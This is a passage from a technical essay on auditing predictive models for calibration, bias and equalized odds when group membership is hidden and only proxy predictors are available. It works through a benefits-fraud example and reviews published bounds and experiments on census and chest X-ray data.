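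ECE(g) ≤ ECE(ĝ) + F.

This gives 0.012 + 0.05 = 0.062 in the example, against a true calibration error of 0.015.

Swapping g and ĝ in the derivation also gives a lower bound, since the proxy group's violation can't exceed the true group's by more than F. If the proxy group had a calibration error of 0.07 and F were 0.05, the true group's error would be at least 0.02. An auditor could then say that the model is miscalibrated in a group whose members nobody can identify. In the example, the proxy group's error of 0.012 is less than F, which is 0.05, so the lower bound is zero.

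### Either side of the crossover

F switches from one formula to the other where the proxy error equals the model's mean squared error. One can hold the squared error fixed and ask how much harm it could cause if all of it fell on the people the proxy misclassifies.

The model in the example has a total squared error of 0.104 × 10,000 = 1,040. No single squared error can exceed 1, so being completely wrong about all 500 misread requests would account for only 500 of that total. The total therefore places no useful limit on the remainder, and F equals the proxy error.

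Suppose the department keeps the same proxy but replaces the model with a much better one, whose mean squared error is 0.0125. The total squared error is then 125. The misread requests contribute the most when all of this error falls on them and is divided equally. Each then has a squared error of 0.25, or an error of 0.5, so together they contribute at most 500 × 0.5 = 250, and F is 0.025. If the model's calibration error in the proxy group is 0.003, the bound for the true group is 0.028.

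A model has to be very accurate to benefit from the square root. For example, a calibrated model with a mean squared error of 0.0125 could give every request a score of about 0.013 or 0.987. With the original model, the square root helps only if the proxy misclassifies more than 10.4% of people, and F is then larger than 0.104. For outcomes as hard to predict as fraud, an auditor with a decent proxy should expect F to equal the proxy error.

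The published version of Bharti and colleagues' paper shows that these worst cases can occur, by constructing populations in which the true violation equals the bound. When the proxy error is larger than the squared error, the model makes no errors on people the proxy classifies correctly, and all its error is spread equally among the members the proxy missed. When the squared error is larger, the model gives a score of 1 to every missed member although the outcome happens to none of them, and it never scores anyone else too low. So no general formula that uses only these inputs can always give a smaller upper bound. An auditor who uses more detail, such as the fact that no request in the example has a score of 1, can sometimes get a smaller one.

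### What the auditor has to know

The proxy's developer supplies err(ĝ), and the auditor computes MSE(f), AE(ĝ) and ECE(ĝ) on the audit sample.

The bound is valid only if err(ĝ) is correct for the population under audit. If the developer gives an error of 0.05 but the proxy misclassifies 8% of claimants, the auditor will report a bound of 0.062 instead of 0.092. This is a danger with race proxies, whose errors vary with an area's racial composition and socioeconomic conditions, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026).

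Bharti and colleagues also assume that both samples are large enough to measure these quantities reliably. If the developer tests the proxy on 1,000 people and finds 50 mistakes, the estimated error rate is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.007. A careful auditor might use 0.064, two standard errors above the estimate, instead of 0.05. The visible violations also have sampling errors and need a similar allowance.

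In return, the auditor doesn't have to assume anything about which people the proxy misclassifies. They may be the same people for whom the model is least accurate. For example, a proxy based on surnames is likely to miss some members who took a spouse's name, and a model could be especially inaccurate for married people.

Earlier methods often depended on assumptions about the proxy's errors. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied a correction meant to equalize true and false positive rates between groups. They found conditions on the errors in the group labels under which the correction still reduces the disparity. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) assumes that, among people with the same true group and outcome, the proxy's guess is unrelated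 to the model's prediction. This could hold if the proxy and the model used suitably independent features. The assumption is hard to believe when both use a person's postcode, and an auditor can't test it without data that link groups to outcomes.

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, had already replaced such assumptions with one the auditor can check. They bounded the gap in true and false positive rates, provided the proxy makes few enough mistakes relative to the observed groups and rates. Computing their bound requires knowing how often the proxy makes each of its two kinds of mistake, whereas the bound for multicalibration requires only the sum of the two rates.

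### From one group to many

For a collection of groups, Bharti and colleagues compute the bound for each group and take the largest. They call the result β for multiaccuracy and γ for multicalibration:

β = max over groups of [F + AE(ĝ)]

γ = max over groups of [F + ECE(ĝ)].

Suppose the collection contains group A from the example; group B, whose members the department can identify exactly from dates of birth; and an invented group C with a poor proxy. The model is the original one, with a mean squared error of 0.104.

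| Group | Proxy error | F | Calibration error in proxy group | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.062 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.091 |

The model is therefore guaranteed to be multicalibrated on these groups with a tolerance of 0.091. That figure comes from group C, even though the model is almost perfectly calibrated in C's proxy group. For B, the bound equals the true calibration error. Someone given only the maximum would learn mainly that C has a bad proxy, so an auditor should publish both terms for every group.

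### Repairing the model on the proxies

If the bound is above the tolerance, the developer can try to lower it by correcting the model on the proxy groups, using the algorithms that normally correct it on recorded ones. Bharti and colleagues prove that the corrected model's bound γ will be no higher than the original's if it meets two conditions:

1. Its largest calibration error in any proxy group is below the original model's smallest.
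2. Its mean squared error is no higher than the original model's.

F never rises when the squared error falls or stays the same. By the first condition, the calibration error in every proxy group is now below the lowest that any of them had before. Both terms of each group's bound have therefore fallen or stayed the same, and so has the maximum over the groups. The same argument works for multiaccuracy, with bias in place of calibration error.

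The developer can correct the scores for group A alone by replacing each one with the actual fraud rate among requests with the same original score and proxy label. Inside the proxy group, the scores of 0.10 and 0.80 become 0.162 and 0.622. Outside it, they become 0.095 and 0.852. The calibration error in the proxy group falls from 0.012 to zero, and the mean squared error falls from 0.104 to 0.102. The bound drops from 0.062 to 0.050.

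The repair lowers the hidden violation, the calibration error in the true group, by 60%, from 0.015 to 0.006. The bound falls by only 19%, and the auditor sees only this smaller improvement. If the proxy had made a different pattern of mistakes, the same repair could have increased the true group's violation, though not above the new bound.

The first condition is much stricter than necessary. With groups A, B and C, the repaired model would need a calibration error below 0.001 in every proxy group, because the original model's error in C is already 0.001. A repair that cut the error from 0.012 to 0.002 in A and B and left the error in C unchanged would fail the condition, although no group's bound had risen. If the collection also includes the whole population, for which the original model is perfectly calibrated, no repair can meet the condition, because calibration error cannot be below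 zero.

The proof would still work if the first condition required only that no proxy group's calibration error increase. A developer who already has a repaired model doesn't need the theorem, because every input to the new bound is observable. The developer can recompute the bound and check whether it fell.

The second condition can fail too. Bharti and colleagues write that existing algorithms can "nearly" achieve both conditions. Their multicalibration algorithm rounds scores to a grid, which can raise the squared error if few corrections follow. For a guaranteed calibration error of 0.01, the increase is at most about 0.0001, too small to matter here. Overfitting is a bigger worry. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, report a trade-off between calibration and overall prediction error, and recommend stopping the corrections early to control it. The developer should therefore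 recompute the bound on data that the repair didn't use.

Calibrating on proxies is simpler to justify than equalising error rates across them. Reducing the calibration error in a proxy group lowers the upper bound on the true group's calibration error, provided the squared error doesn't rise. For error rates, Bharti, Yi and Sulam show that making true and false positive rates equal across proxy groups minimises the worst-case gap between the true groups only if the proxy misses as many members as it wrongly includes. If these numbers differ, the model with the smallest worst-case gap has unequal rates across the proxy groups.

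### The floor set by the proxy

Once a model f is perfectly calibrated in the proxy group, ECE(ĝ) is zero and the bound equals F. Changing f does not change the proxy error err(ĝ), so further correction on the proxy can lower the bound only by reducing the squared error, and only once the squared error falls below err(ĝ).

For group A, the repaired model has reached this floor at 0.050. To bring F down to 0.010 with the same proxy, the developer would need a mean squared error of 0.010² / 0.05 = 0.002, one-fiftieth of the repaired model's. Fraud would have to be almost perfectly predictable from the data on file. Some of the squared error comes from differences between people that aren't recorded in the file, and no model restricted to X can remove it.

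The position is worse for the three-group collection, where removing every visible calibration error lowers the maximum only from 0.091 to 0.090, because C's proxy error accounts for nearly all of it. If the tolerance is 0.05, repairing this model cannot bring the maximum within it, and the developer should spend the money on a better proxy for C or on collecting real labels.

F is also the bound that the same proxy would give for a sound model with the same squared error, so it is the benchmark for judging a failed audit. The original model's bound for A exceeds F by only 0.012, which is the calibration error in the proxy group.

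### Extending the bound to other losses

The derivation uses very little about calibration. Let L be any loss between 0 and 1 that the auditor can compute from the audit sample, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Putting L in place of f − Y gives

E[gL] ≤ E[ĝL] + min(err(ĝ), √(E[L²] · err(ĝ))).

Bharti and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows directly from their proof. The left-hand side is the part of the model's total error that falls on group members. The loss could also be a grade for a written answer, as long as the grade is between 0 and 1 and the proxy can classify the person who received the answer.

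Suppose staff treat every request scored 0.80 as fraud and every other request as honest. They make 1,200 total mistakes, 275 of them in the proxy group. The average squared loss is 0.12, so the square root is 0.077 and the smaller limit is again the proxy error, or 500 requests. Therefore, at most 775 of the mistakes, about 65%, can be in the true group. The true group actually has 300 of them, or 25%, and makes up 10% of the population.

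Because a loss is never negative, outsiders whom the proxy wrongly includes can't lower the proxy group's total. The true group's total can exceed the proxy group's only because of members the proxy missed. If the developer reports that the proxy misses 200 members, the auditor can add 200 instead of 500, and the limit falls to 475 mistakes, or about 40%. This doesn't work for bias, because outsiders' errors can be positive or negative and can cancel some of the group's own.

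Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, had earlier proved a related bound on group averages, for any measure whose values differ by at most 1 between cases. If the proxy group and the true group are the same size, their averages can differ by at most the fraction of true members that the proxy misses. In the example, the sizes would match if the proxy wrongly included 200 outsiders instead of 300. The true group's average loss could then exceed the proxy group's by at most 0.20, since the proxy misses 200 of the 1,000 members. Dividing the total proxy error of 0.04 by the group share of 0.10 would give a looser bound of 0.40.

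## What the published bounds say about each member of a group

Bharti and colleagues tested their bounds on American census data and on chest X-rays. In all three experiments, repairing a badly calibrated model on the proxy groups lowered the bound considerably. But the bounds are weighted by group size, and dividing them by each group's share shows that they guarantee little to members of large groups and often nothing to members of small ones.

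### The experiments

The census data come from the 2018 American Community Survey for California and cover about 200,000 people. In the first task, ACSIncome, a model predicts whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and Bharti and colleagues hid race. In the second, ACSPublicCoverage, a model predicts whether people with incomes below $30,000 who aren't eligible for Medicare have public health insurance, and they hid sex. They used 60% of the data to train the models and proxies, 30% to repair the models, and 10% to evaluate the results. The proxies were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

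The third experiment used 127,118 X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset, and a model that checks them for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Here both race and sex were hidden, and a neural network guessed them from the X-ray itself. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) notes that neural networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray very accurately, although expert radiologists apparently can't.

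The table gives the upper bound on the largest size-weighted calibration error in any group, when the model is a decision tree.

| Task | Hidden attributes | Bound before repair | Bound after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| CheXpert | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Most of the other models needed no repair. On the census tasks, logistic regression and random forests were already well calibrated in both the true and the proxy groups. On the X-rays, logistic regression and a neural network trained end to end had bounds of 0.11 and 0.12 without repair, slightly better than the repaired tree's. Every model was multiaccurate from the start. The large improvements therefore all come from decision trees, which a developer who cared about calibrated probabilities would probably not have chosen.

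Two entries in the paper's appendix look like mistakes. It gives the X-ray proxy for White patients an error of 0.920, but the main text has 0.092. With an error of 0.920, a bound of 0.12 would require a mean squared error below 0.016, which is implausibly low for this task. The appendix also repeats the ACSIncome proxy errors for ACSPublicCoverage, including an error of zero for women, even though sex was the hidden attribute in that experiment. The main text gives 0.079 for women, which fits the repaired bound of 0.09.

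### Dividing by the group's share

Hansen and colleagues published the size of each group for the same income task, state and year. The table compares these shares with the proxy errors.

| Group | Share | Proxy error | Proxy error ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.2855 | 0.123 | 0.43 |
| Asian people | 0.1672 | 0.060 | 0.36 |
| Black adults | 0.0435 | 0.044 | 1.01 |
| American Indians | 0.0066 | 0.007 | 1.06 |
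| Multiracial people | 0.0419 | 0.047 | 1.12 |
| Black women | 0.0222 | 0.0269 | 1.21 |

The last column gives the lowest per-member bound the group can get with this proxy, which requires the model to be perfectly calibrated in the proxy group. It assumes that F equals the proxy error, which holds unless the model's mean squared error is smaller. Hansen and colleagues' neural networks were right about 80% of the time on this task, and a calibrated model with that accuracy has a mean squared error of at least 0.10. With such a model, only White women could have an F below their proxy error, and their bound would fall no lower than 0.39.

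The ratio is above 1 for the last four groups. No model's average error per member can exceed 1, so these four bounds are vacuous. The same is true of the bounds on bias, which use the same F.

A proxy that labels everyone a non-member makes one mistake for each member, so its error equals the group's share. Its proxy group is empty and has no visible violation, so the bound is exactly 1 per member. This proxy takes no data to build, and the random forests did no better for these four groups. For Black adults and American Indians, the forest's error is so close to the group's share that the forest may have put almost nobody in the group. For multiracial people and Black women, the forest's error is several standard errors above the share, so it probably made more mistakes than the empty proxy would have.

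A proxy makes fewer mistakes than the empty one only if more than half of the people it puts in the group are members, because each member it finds removes a mistake and each outsider it includes adds one. This is hard to achieve for a rare group. Suppose 220 people in a population of 10,000 are Black women, and a proxy picks out 300 people, 120 of whom are Black women. It misses 100 members and includes 180 outsiders, so it makes 280 mistakes, compared with 220 for the empty proxy. But 40% of the people it picks are members, against 2.2% of the population, so it provides a lot of information about who is in the group. The bound doesn't reflect this information because it depends on the proxy's quality only through the total number of mistakes.

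A proxy error of 2.7% of the population is very large for a group that makes up 2% of it. Bharti and colleagues describe the errors of these proxies as small, which they are as fractions of the whole population.

### What a tolerance of 0.13 allows

After repair, the ACSIncome tree is guaranteed to be multicalibrated with a tolerance of 0.13. Nearly all of this tolerance probably comes from the proxy error for White women, which is 0.123. The guarantee limits the average calibration error to 0.46 for a White woman and 0.78 for an Asian person.

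For any group with a population share below 0.13, the guarantee is uninformative, because a size-weighted violation can't exceed the group's share. Five of the nine groups in Hansen and colleagues' list are this small: the four with vacuous bounds and seniors, who make up 7.4% of the population. The auditor could instead calculate the calibration error for seniors exactly, because the data include age.

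The X-ray proxies are better. The shares below come from Glocker and colleagues' counts for the 38,240 scans in the test set.

| Group | Share | Proxy error | Proxy error ÷ share | 0.13 ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 0.780 | 0.092 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Men | 0.582 | 0.027 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Women | 0.418 | 0.027 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| White women | 0.316 | 0.062 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Asian patients | 0.148 | 0.068 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
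| Black patients | 0.072 | 0.039 | 0.54 | 1.81 |
| Asian women | 0.065 | 0.034 | 0.52 | 2.00 |
| Black women | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.57 | 3.69 |

Every proxy here is more accurate than the empty one, so a separate bound for each group could be informative for all of them. But the reported maximum of 0.13 is vacuous for Black patients, Asian women and Black women, and for Asian men and Black men, who aren't in the table. Even the best possible bound for Black patients allows an average error of 0.54.

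Models sometimes perform worse for groups of this size. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, used recorded race to study the same X-rays. They built three disease detectors on a foundation model, a large pretrained network that turns each X-ray into features for other models to use. The detectors were 10.7% to 11.6% worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients than their average across groups.

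Their measure was the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so the result can't be converted directly into a calibration error. To illustrate the scale, suppose the scores of Black patients had an average calibration error of 0.11. The size-weighted violation would then be 0.008, about one sixteenth of the 0.13 tolerance and one fifth of the proxy's error. The proxy audit could not distinguish a failure of this size from the proxy's own mistakes.

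### How accurate the proxy has to be

Suppose an auditor wants to certify that members of a group face an average error of at most τ (tau). The size-weighted bound must then be no higher than τ·P(g). Since the visible violation in the proxy group can't be negative, this requires

F ≤ τ·P(g).

Whatever remains of τ·P(g) after subtracting F is the most visible violation the model can have and still pass.

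In the earlier example of benefit requests, the group's share is 0.10, so certifying an average error of 0.05 per member requires F to be at most 0.005. If F equals the proxy error, the proxy can make at most 50 mistakes in 10,000 requests, but it makes 500.

To meet the same tolerance of 0.05 per member, the real ACSIncome proxy for Asian people would also have to make about seven times fewer mistakes, and the one for Black women about 24 times fewer. Of the 11 groups in the X-ray experiment, only men have a proxy accurate enough, with an error of 0.027 against a limit of 0.029. To stay within the tolerance, the model's calibration error in the proxy group for men could be at most about 0.002.

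When F equals the proxy error, the rule limits the number of mistakes per group member. For τ = 0.05, the members the proxy misses and the outsiders it includes must together number no more than 5% of the group. For every 1,000 members, for instance, it could miss 25 and wrongly include 25 others. This limit is the same for groups of every size, but smaller groups require higher overall accuracy. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the proxy must classify at least 99.95% of the population correctly.

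The developer also has to show that the proxy is this accurate. If a proxy makes no mistakes in a test on n people, the usual 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. To show that the error rate is below 0.0005, the developer therefore needs to test the proxy on about 6,000 people and find no mistakes.

The proxy can be less accurate if the model is very accurate, but only if the model's mean squared error is below τ·P(g), which is 0.005 in the benefits example. With a mean squared error of 0.001, the proxy could make 250 mistakes instead of 50.

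### The case for size-weighted bounds

Derhake and colleagues defend size weighting on the grounds that nobody can reliably detect errors in tiny groups, which is a good but limited argument. Hansen and colleagues excluded groups with shares below 0.5% for a similar reason, since the data needed for multicalibration grows in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share. Hansen and colleagues also point out that an audit of only large groups may offer little more than ordinary calibration over the whole population.

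But most of the groups with vacuous bounds aren't tiny. The California data include 4,353 Black women. If their race were recorded, an auditor could measure the model's bias among them with a standard error below 0.008 per member, easily small enough to detect a bias of 0.05. The bound for Black women is vacuous because the proxy makes too many mistakes. Size weighting makes this hard to see because the weighted bound is smaller for Black women (0.03) than for White women (0.13), even though only the bound for White women rules anything out.

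The bounds can be informative for groups that are large or whose membership is easy to predict, as long as the auditor reports each group separately. The X-ray proxy for sex is wrong for 2.7% of scans. Logistic regression and the neural network had calibration errors of at most about 0.03 in every proxy group, so the bound for women is at most about 0.057, or 0.14 per woman. The bound for White patients is about 0.16 per patient. These bounds are too loose to certify an average error of 0.05, but they rule out very bad calibration.

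The proxy for White patients also improves on the simplest guess for a group this large, which is that every patient is White. That guess is wrong for 22% of scans and gives a per-member bound of at least 0.28. The trained proxy lowers this minimum to 0.12.

In the ACSPublicCoverage experiment, the repaired bound of 0.09 would come to about 0.18 per woman if women are half of that population. However, the proxy's inputs included a question about giving birth in the past year, which the survey asks only of women aged 15 to 50, so anyone with a recorded answer, yes or no, is a woman. An office that processes benefit claims is unlikely to have a field that reveals the hidden attribute so directly.

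A high upper bound can also show that a model is miscalibrated. Bharti and colleagues call the X-ray tree's bound of 0.42 an early warning that the model may be badly calibrated in some groups. A group's true violation is at least its upper bound minus twice F. No proxy in the X-ray experiment has an error above 0.092, so some true group must have a size-weighted calibration error of at least 0.42 − 0.184, or about 0.24. The tree was therefore certainly miscalibrated, and stopping its use would have been justified.

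The same calculation for ACSPublicCoverage gives at least 0.09. For ACSIncome, twice the largest proxy error is 0.246, which is more than the bound of 0.21. The bound alone therefore doesn't prove that the income tree was miscalibrated in any true group.

The alarm in the X-ray experiment can only have come from a large group, because the visible violation was at least 0.33 and a visible violation can't exceed the proxy group's share of the scans. The proxy groups for Black and Asian patients are all too small to have caused it. An error that large in a group that large would probably also have shown up in an ordinary calibration check on all patients, which needs no proxy.

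This alarm could never go off for Black women. Their proxy group contains at most 5.5% of the scans (their share plus the proxy error), and F adds at most 0.020. Even if the model were completely wrong about everyone in the proxy group, the size-weighted bound would be at most 0.075, well below the 0.13 reported for the repaired tree. To make the alarm work for Black women, the auditor has to divide the group's bound by its share of the scans and compare the result with 0.57, the bound a perfectly calibrated model would get from the same proxy.

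## What two separate datasets can and cannot reveal

The simple bound uses only the proxy's total number of mistakes, which is a small part of what the two datasets contain. An auditor can get a tighter bound by using more of the data. In the example of 10,000 benefit requests, the bound on the model's bias drops from 0.54 per member to 0.22. But no calculation can lower it to the true figure of 0.05, because part of the group's error doesn't show up in either dataset.

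### The hidden part of the bias

Let p(X) be the true probability that a person with features X belongs to the group. Everyone with the same X gets the same score f, so for these people the average of g(f − Y) is p·f minus the fraction who are members and also have the outcome. If membership and outcome were unrelated among them, that fraction would be p times their outcome rate. The covariance, Cov(g, Y | X), is the amount by which the real fraction differs from this. Averaging over all values of X gives

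E[g(f − Y)] = E[p(X)(f − Y)] − E[Cov(g, Y | X)].

The left-hand side is the size-weighted bias in the true group. The auditor can measure the first term on the right by weighting each case in the audit sample by p(X), which a developer can estimate from the reference sample. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* describes training such a soft proxy, which predicts expected membership from the other features. Measuring the second term requires group labels and outcomes for the same people, and neither dataset has both.

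The covariance is easier to interpret in another form:

Cov(g, Y | X) = p(1 − p) × (members' outcome rate − outsiders' outcome rate),

where both rates are for people with the same X. Suppose that, among claimants with identical files, members commit fraud at a rate of 5% and outsiders at a rate of 15%. Then something that isn't in the file is related to both membership and fraud. It could be a difference in circumstances, such as insecure housing. It could also be a difference in treatment, since the department records a refusal by staff as fraud, and staff may refuse one group more readily than another.

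The hidden term is zero if X determines membership, if X determines the outcome, or if members and non-members with the same X have the same outcome rate.

Auditing the model over a very rich class of functions of X addresses only the first term. If the class contains p(X), a model that passes with tolerance α has a first term no larger than α. That is probably why Kim and colleagues' correction helped minority groups even though the algorithm had no data on who belonged to them.

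But it does nothing about the second term. If a model's score equals the true outcome rate at every X, then E[c(X)(f − Y)] is zero for any function c(X), and the model passes every such audit. Its bias in the hidden group is the negative of the average covariance, which may be large. A bigger class, a better learning algorithm or more data of the same two kinds would not help, because all these tests use only X and Y.

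### The narrowest possible interval

The auditor can still work out how large the hidden term could be. Within a cell, a set of people with the same X, each person is a member or not and has the outcome or not, which makes four combinations. The reference sample gives the membership rate p and the audit sample gives the outcome rate q, so the only remaining unknown is r, the fraction who are members and have the outcome.

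This fraction can't be larger than p or q. If p and q add up to more than 1, the two sets must also overlap by at least p + q − 1. So

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ r ≤ min(p, q).

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits. The size-weighted bias in the cell is p·f − r, so limits on r give limits on the bias.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, used these limits to study gaps between groups in decision rates and error rates. They proved that two separate datasets can't determine such a gap unless the shared features perfectly predict either group membership or the outcomes (for a gap in decision rates, the decision). Otherwise the data determine only an interval for the gap, a situation statisticians call partial identification. For two groups, they showed that averaging the limits over X gives a sharp interval, meaning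 that it contains exactly the values consistent with both datasets. For a group's decision rate, the interval runs from E[max(0, p + q − 1)]/P(g) to E[min(p, q)]/P(g), where q is now the rate of positive decisions at each X.

The same reasoning gives a sharp interval for bias:

E[p·f − min(p, q)] ≤ E[g(f − Y)] ≤ E[p·f − max(0, p + q − 1)].

Suppose a cell has a score f of 0.5, an outcome rate of 0.5 and a membership probability p of 0.2. The fraction r of people in the cell who are members and have the outcome can be anything from 0 to 0.2, because none or all of the members could have it. Since p·f is 0.1, the bias, r − p·f, lies between −0.10 and 0.10. Dividing by p gives a limit of 0.5 per member. A hard proxy would classify everyone in this cell as a non-member, and its error of 0.2 gives a simple bound of 0.20 on the size of the bias, twice the sharp limit.

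If the membership probability is 0.9, r must be between 0.4 and 0.5, so the bias is at most 0.05. This is again half of the simple bound, but it comes to only about 0.056 per member. The members' outcome rate can't be far from 0.5 because outsiders make up only a tenth of the cell.

The improvement isn't always a factor of two. The table adds two cells with rarer outcomes, and each row is calculated as if the whole population looked like that cell.

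| Membership probability p | Score and outcome rate | Sharp limit | Simple bound | Sharp limit per member | Simple bound per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

In the last row, the sharp limit is less than a third of the simple bound. Only 10% of people have the outcome, so even if all of those people were members, the members' rate would be 25%, which is 0.15 above the score. In the third row, the group is smaller than the set of people with the outcome, so every member could have it, and the sharp limit is barely below the simple bound.

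This means the data can't rule out large errors for small groups that are hard to identify. Suppose that, at every X, the probability of membership is no higher than the outcome rate and no higher than one minus the outcome rate. Then the data can't rule out that all the members with a given X have the outcome, or that none do. Even for a model whose score is exactly right at every X, the sharp limit is at least 0.5 per member for both bias and calibration error. Many of the Black women in the Californian income data probably meet this condition, since the trained proxy made more mistakes about who belongs to that group than a proxy that puts nobody in it.

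### The benefits example again

An auditor can use these limits without knowing p at every X. The auditor only needs to sort people into cells by the model's score and the proxy's value, then count the group members in each cell. The developer can do the counting because the reference sample contains X, so the model can score the people in it. The last column of the table shows the true figures, which the auditor can't see.

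| Score | Proxy's answer | Requests | Members | Frauds | Fewest possible frauds by members | Most possible | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Member | 650 | 400 | 105 | 0 | 105 | 80 |
| 0.10 | Outsider | 7,350 | 100 | 695 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.80 | Member | 450 | 400 | 280 | 230 | 280 | 240 |
| 0.80 | Outsider | 1,550 | 100 | 1,320 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,400 | 230 | 585 | 400 |

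The model predicts 450 frauds among the 1,000 members, which could be up to 220 too many or up to 135 too few. The size-weighted bias is therefore at most 0.022, compared with 0.054 from the simple bound. For calibration error, the auditor takes the worst case at each score separately. The gap is at most 155 requests at the low score and 170 at the high one, so the calibration error is at most 0.0325, or about 0.33 per member, compared with 0.62 from the simple bound.

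Some extra counting brings a large improvement, so an auditor who can get these counts should use them. But 0.33 is still more than six times a tolerance of 0.05. More than half of the remaining width of the range for the total number of frauds comes from the 200 members the proxy missed, who are scattered among 8,700 other requests and could all be frauds or all be honest.

Using four cells also answers a practical objection. Bharti and colleagues pointed out in their earlier paper on equalized odds that Kallus and colleagues' limits depend on the exact probabilities at each X. It is unclear how the limits change when estimates of those probabilities are wrong, and calculating the limits becomes intractable when X is an image. With a few cells, the auditor needs only a few counts, each with ordinary sampling error. The interval is wider than the sharp one for the full X, but it is still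 valid if both samples come from the same population.

### How wide the intervals are on real data

Kallus and colleagues tested their method on two datasets in which the true groups were known. The first contained American mortgage applications from 2011–12 by people with incomes up to $100,000. They used 14,903 applications as the sample that recorded decisions, and the full set of records as the sample that recorded race. The two samples shared the applicant's county, income or both.

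All the intervals for the gap in approval rates contained the true gap, but they were too wide to rule out a gap of zero. Adding income to county barely narrowed them. Sampling error was small, so more applications of the same kind would not have narrowed them much either.

The second dataset covered 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly from person to person. Kallus and colleagues built an algorithm that recommends a high or a low dose, and asked how often it recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. The shared features were genetic variants and current medications. Using the genetic variants alone, they could show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. When they added medications, they could also show that it was more likely to recommend one to Black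 patients than to everyone else. The comparison between White and Black patients remained unclear.

Warfarin dosing is an unusually favourable case, because the same genetic variants help predict both race and the right dose. A benefits office or a lender is much more likely to have data such as county and income.

### What goes wrong with a single estimate

Many auditors want one number instead of an interval. They can get it by thresholding, which assigns each person to a group when the proxy's probability for that group is high enough, or by weighting each person by that probability. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) derives the error of both methods for the gap in loan approval rates between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group.

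In the first example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 advantaged and 30 disadvantaged applicants, and a poor one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for advantaged applicants and 30% for disadvantaged ones, a gap of 40 points. Thresholding counts everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, so it gives a gap of 100 points, whereas weighting gives exactly 40.

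In the second example, the lender approves disadvantaged applicants at a higher rate than advantaged applicants within each neighbourhood: 80% against 70% in the rich one, and 30% against 20% in the poor one. The true overall gap is still 10 points in favour of the advantaged group, because more of its members live in the rich neighbourhood. Thresholding gives an estimate of 46 points, and weighting gives 18, still nearly double the true gap.

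Chen and colleagues proved that the weighted estimate of a group's approval rate is wrong by exactly −E[Cov(g, Y | X)]/P(g), where Y is approval. This error is the hidden term from the identity divided by the group's share. It is zero in the first example because neighbours are treated alike regardless of group.

Thresholding has a second source of error. It replaces a group's members with the people who live where that group predominates, and members who live elsewhere may fare differently. The two errors can reinforce each other or partly cancel.

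Thresholding exaggerated the racial gaps and weighting understated them in a test on about 17 million real mortgage applications, with the racial make-up of each census tract as the proxy. The exaggeration grew as the threshold rose, and so did the share of applicants with no assigned race, from 6.5% at a threshold of 0.5 to 63% at 0.9. The lowest threshold gave the smallest error, but Chen and colleagues warn against choosing it for that reason, because two errors happened to offset each other.

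Missing group labels are a more serious obstacle to auditing accuracy than to auditing parity. If a model decides every application automatically, its decision depends only on X, so the hidden covariance term is zero. An auditor who knows p(X) for all the model's inputs can then calculate the gap in approval rates exactly. A calibration audit compares scores with what people later did, which X rarely determines, so the covariance can be nonzero.

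Thresholding can still make a parity audit misleading, even when the proxy is the best possible guess from X. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, a model's scores have identical distributions in both proxy groups, but 40% of one true group scores in the lower half of the range, compared with 60% of the other.

The second example starts with a model that uses the true group label and gives both groups the same distribution of scores. When the model uses the proxy's guess instead, 25% of one group and 50% of the other get a score in the upper half of the range. A developer who corrects a model using guessed labels may therefore fail to make it fair to the real groups.

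In both counterexamples the scores depend only on X, so weighting by p(X) would have revealed the disparity. The cell with p = 0.2 is a worse case because a model can be exactly right for every group that can be defined from X while the members' true outcome rate is anywhere from 0% to 100%.

### Tight bounds for equalized odds

Equalized odds requires a model to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in two groups. The equalized-odds paper by Bharti and colleagues bounds the gap in each rate using only a hard proxy and its two kinds of mistake.

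For a given outcome, let rᵢ be the fraction of the population that the proxy puts in group i and that has the outcome, and let aᵢ be the fraction of those people whom the model flags. Let Uᵢ be the fraction of the population that the proxy wrongly puts in group i. The result requires, for both groups,

Uᵢ/rᵢ ≤ aᵢ ≤ 1 − Uᵢ/rᵢ.

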